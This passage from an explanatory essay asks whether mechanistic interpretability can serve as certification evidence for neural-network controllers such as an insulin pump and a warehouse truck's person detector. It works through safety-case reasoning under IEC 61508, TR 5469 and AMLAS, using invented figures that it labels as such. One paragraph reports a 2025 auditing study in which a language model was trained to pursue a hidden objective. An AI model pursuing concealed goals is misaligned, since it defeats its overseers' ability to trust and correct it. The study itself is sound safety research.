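For comparison, TS 61508-3-2 (IEC, 2024) describes evidence from using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software. It assumes that developers work from a formal specification of the safety requirements. Developers could write at least part of such a formal specification for an insulin controller, but not for a person detector.

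Independent assessment also becomes more demanding. At SIL 2, the 61508 Association's guidance highly recommends an independent person or an independent department, depending on the project. IEC 61508 favours the department when the design or technology is novel, as it would be here. At SIL 3, the choice is between an independent department and an independent organisation.

Alongside valid scientific evidence from a trial, an analysis of a network's weights could help FDA reviewers judge how widely the results apply, but it cannot show that patients benefit. Suppose a pump trial included only a dozen people under 50 kg, and the maker found that its network scales every dose in proportion to body weight. That would be a reason to expect similar results in lighter patients, though a reviewer would probably still want data from them.

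A maker can also use an explanation of a network to replace it. TR 5469 notes that a person can sometimes extract knowledge from a trained model and write it as traditional software. If analysts found that the pump's network computes something close to a known formula with three adjusted coefficients, the maker could discard the network and program the formula. Reviewers would then test the program by ordinary methods, so its approval would not depend on whether the analysts had understood the network correctly. This is the easiest route to certification, but it gives up anything the network did better than the formula.

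A maker who keeps the network would most naturally put the explanation in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The best-known method for building one for machine learning is AMLAS, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. At each stage, developers collect evidence and fill in a template that links it to a safety claim. At the verification stage, they mainly use testing and formal verification, and they could present interpretability results alongside these.

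### Could a mechanism support claims about untested inputs?

The case for accepting such evidence builds on the way safety engineers already think about software:

1. A frozen network's dangerous errors are systematic failures, so they come from its design, including its weights.
2. Tests only sample the network's behaviour and can miss rare errors.
3. The same weights compute the output for every input, tested or not.
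4. Analysts can find the mechanism in those weights and describe it correctly.
5. Their description therefore supports claims about inputs that nobody has tested.

The first premise follows from the definition of a systematic failure, but many design faults lie outside the weights. Ladkin describes a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her, but its classification of her kept changing during the last five seconds before the crash. Uber had also disabled the braking system that the car's manufacturer had installed. Explaining how a network classified any single image would not have revealed that this system was disabled.

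The second premise is true, but most interpretability experiments also rely on a sample of images. Descriptions derived from the weights do not rely on a sample, but researchers have produced them mainly for small networks. The third premise is a fact about arithmetic and does not imply that one mechanism dominates everywhere.

The argument is weakest at the fourth premise. As an invented example, suppose analysts describe the truck detector's score as

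*s* = 0.6*S* + 0.4*V* + *r*,

where *S* measures from 0 to 1 how clearly a body's outline shows, *V* is 1 for someone in a yellow vest and 0 for anyone else, and *r* is everything the explanation leaves out. The truck brakes when *s* exceeds 0.45. On the images that the analysts tried, *r* always lay between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Worker | *S* | *V* | Score without *r* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
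| Standing in good light, with vest | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | Detected |
| Standing in good light, no vest | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | Detected |
| Crouching in dim light, with vest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | Detected |
| Crouching in dim light, no vest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Missed |

The prediction in the last row is useful even before anyone has tested the detector on such workers, because the maker can photograph a few and check whether the detector misses them. If it does, the hazard is real, even if the explanation is incomplete.

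The prediction in the third row is much harder to rely on. The crouching worker in a vest is safe only if *r* never falls below −0.25. The analysts know that *r* stayed small on their own images, but the claim was supposed to cover other images, such as one with glare from a wet floor. To establish it, they would have to prove a limit on *r* for every image the camera could produce. Compact proofs have given useful limits of this kind only for small networks. The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, in which a maker can use a partial explanation to decide where to look for failures but not to rule them out elsewhere.

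### Should assessors distrust explanations?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations deserve little weight because current methods can't reliably justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient. A doctor who sees a heat map over a chest X-ray will tend to assume that the model found something sensible in the highlighted part. The paper recommends thorough validation of the model's performance instead, but accepts that explanations can help developers find faults and audit a system.

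In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) raise the related objection that many explanations come from a second, simpler algorithm fitted to the outputs of the one being explained. The reasons it gives may therefore not be the reasons for the decision. The authors want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, and to require clinical trials for more products.

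The objection that a second model may not faithfully explain the original applies to some mechanistic interpretability methods more than others. Activation patching changes the network's own computation and needs no second model. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, and its reconstructions can leave out information that the original network uses. An assessor should therefore give more weight to an experiment on the original network than to a list of features named using a sparse autoencoder.

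Medicine has long used drugs without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for seven decades before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and US drug labels may state that the mechanism is unknown. This precedent is persuasive for the pump's effect on glucose control, which a trial can measure. It is less persuasive for the truck and for rare harms from the pump, because the makers can't run trials large enough to detect such rare failures, such as one missed encounter in ten million for the truck. Other reasons for confidence matter more in these cases.

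In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) recommends models that people can read from the start instead of black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also disputes, particularly for data with meaningful variables, the belief that readable models are generally less accurate.

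Rudin's advice suits the pump well, because the pump's inputs have clear meanings. A maker should at least have to show that a readable controller performs worse before asking an assessor to study an opaque one. The truck's inputs are pixels, which have no individual meaning. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but someone still has to check that the network's idea of similarity matches a person's. TR 5469 also cautions that even decision trees, usually considered readable, can become too complex to understand in real applications.

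Ladkin wants a model to be traceable, meaning that it can produce on request a chain of reasoning showing that its answer is correct or justified. His example is a medical scanner that names the organs it has identified and the areas it has flagged as concerning, so that a doctor can check them. The truck's detector could similarly mark a head, a torso and two legs. That would help a reviewer investigate a false alarm, but when the detector misses a person, there may be nothing for it to mark.

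*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) considers explanations as part of a safety case for a system that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator. Jia and colleagues used explanation methods to examine what influenced the system's predictions, and included the results as supporting evidence. They concluded that such methods are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. This is the most convincing of these positions for certification, because it uses explanations for a specific purpose and relies on other evidence for the rest of the safety argument. It is also compatible with most of what Ghassemi and colleagues say, since they object mainly to explanations for patients and doctors at the moment of a decision.

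### What an assessor would need

By early December 2026, no notified body, FDA official or standards committee appeared to have published criteria for accepting a mechanistic explanation as evidence about a controller. Assessors have long experience with other kinds of evidence, and their conditions for accepting it suggest what they would reasonably ask of a mechanistic explanation.

The maker first has to state a claim that an assessor could check and find false, such as "Replacing a yellow vest with a dark jacket lowers the detector's score by no more than 0.1 for crouching workers in dim light." "The detector understands what a person is" is too vague to check. The maker should choose the images and the limit before running the experiment, because otherwise it could adjust them until the claim held.

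A search that finds no faults is informative only if the same method usually finds faults that exist. IEC 61508 lists a way to test this, called error seeding, in which testers plant known faults and count how many they recover. An annex to TR 5469 treats the method as applicable to AI elements. A maker could train 40 copies of the detector, each with a different planted weakness, and give them to analysts who don't know what to look for. If the analysts found 30 of the weaknesses, or 75%, the maker could be 95% confident that their true detection rate for weaknesses of that sort was at least 61%.

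The assessor could then put a number on a clean result. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the real detector had such a weakness. If the analysts find nothing, and never raise false alarms, the chance falls to

0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%.

The reduction is worthwhile, but a 6% doubt is very large compared with the failure rates in IEC 61508. The calculation also assumes that planted weaknesses are as easy to find as natural ones, but planted ones may well be easier.

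Anthropic carried out a similar exercise on a language model in 2025. Its researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one planted objective are too few to establish a detection rate, and the training data may have helped the successful teams as much as the weights did.

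A finding should be repeatable, meaning that a second team reaches it without having seen the first team's account. This can fail, since careful teams have explained the same kind of small network differently. Agreement on predictions matters more than agreement on wording, so each team could write down what the detector will do with 200 new images, and the assessor could compare both lists with the results. Two teams with the same tools may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

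IEC 61508 distinguishes tools that can introduce a fault into the product, such as a compiler, from tools that can only fail to reveal one, such as test software. Interpretability software is usually the second kind, but it can still mislead, as attribution patching did on one robot model. TR 5469 proposes four checks for simulators: whether the tool suits the purpose, can reveal faults, has correct code, and produces results that match reality. With small changes, these checks would also work for interpretability software. As part of qualifying the software, a maker could test it on a small network whose weights an engineer had written by hand, so the mechanism was already known.

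An interpretability finding lapses when the maker retrains the network, because the new weights can contain a new mechanism. The maker can rerun the experiment automatically, as software developers rerun old tests. This works best if the maker defined the experiment by images, such as the same worker with and without a vest, rather than by a specific unit, such as unit 212 in layer 9, which may represent something else in the new version. For an adaptive controller, a finding would describe only the weights at the time of analysis.

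### A safety case for the truck's person detector

Suppose a conventional laser scanner gives the truck its SIL 2 protection, and the network brakes for people the scanner misses, such as someone crouching below its beam beside a pallet. The maker uses AMLAS to structure the safety argument for the network. The figures below are invented.

After defining the detector's role, the maker requires the detector to find at least 99% of people in every pairing of five postures and four light levels. The maker then trains the network and tests it on 30,000 held-out images, 1,500 for each pairing. The detector misses 36 people in all. The worst pairing, crouching in dim light, has 12 misses (0.8%), so the detector meets the requirement in every pairing.

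The maker's analysts then train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. One feature responds to yellow vests, and the score drops sharply when they remove this feature while the network processes images of crouching workers in dim light. The maker had not listed vests as something to vary, and 97% of the people in its images were wearing one. Of the 1,500 images in the worst pairing, only 45 show a worker without a vest, and the detector missed five of these. The analysts therefore predict that it will miss many more workers without vests.

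To check, the maker photographs crouching workers in dim light in several warehouses, 2,000 times with a vest and 2,000 times without. The detector misses 10 with a vest (0.5%) and 240 without (12%). This directed test establishes the hazard, and an assessor could accept it without taking a position on sparse autoencoders.

The maker arguably didn't need the autoencoder. Somebody who looked through the 36 missed images might have noticed the five workers without vests, and an experienced warehouse manager might have asked about visitors at the start. Makers should try these simpler methods first. The internal analysis is worth doing when the network relies on something people would not think to look for, such as a reflection on the floor or a pattern of shelving.

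Like ISO 14971 for medical devices, Annex III puts safer design first and warnings last. It also puts protective equipment for workers in the last step, so once the maker knows about the hazard, it cannot simply tell warehouses to make everyone wear a vest. The maker collects 20,000 more images of people without vests and retrains the network. On a fresh set of 2,000 images of crouching workers without vests, the new version misses eight, or 0.4%. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below about 0.7% for workers and aisles like those in the images.

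The maker also considers adding a second supplier's network to catch what the first misses. At the 12% miss rate from before the retraining, two detectors with independent errors would both miss about 29 of the 2,000 workers without vests. When the maker tests the second network alongside its old one, both miss the same 190. The second network also relies on vests, so it would have added little protection for these workers. TR 5469 mentions explainability in connection with this kind of shared failure, but it calls for developers to show through simulation that redundant networks don't fail together.

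The resulting safety case contains claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner and brake stop the truck for people in the scanner's field | Scanner certificate, braking tests | The SIL 2 claim, without relying on the network |
| The new detector finds crouching workers in dim light without vests | 8 misses in 2,000 new images, and a much weaker effect of the vest feature | A miss rate below 1% in similar aisles |
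| The test data vary everything the detector relies on | A revised list of attributes that includes vests | Only for attributes that somebody has identified |
| The detector has no other dangerous weakness | A further search that found nothing | A modest increase in confidence, if the search has a known detection rate |

The last claim would have to be strong before the network could replace the scanner. Finding the vest problem doesn't strengthen it much. It may even lower an assessor's confidence, because a detector with one serious weakness that its maker overlooked could easily have another.

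The law gives makers a reason not to look inside their networks. A maker who analyses the weights and finds a hazard has to record it in the risk assessment and address it, which takes time and money. A competitor that assesses its own truck without examining the network has no such finding to record. Notified bodies could reduce this advantage by asking every applicant whether and how it has looked for unintended dependencies, but they may never review a truck with a frozen detector developed in-house.

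When the maker retrains the detector the following year, it has to repeat the vest experiment on the new weights. It also has to search again for other weaknesses, because the new images may have taught the network another shortcut.
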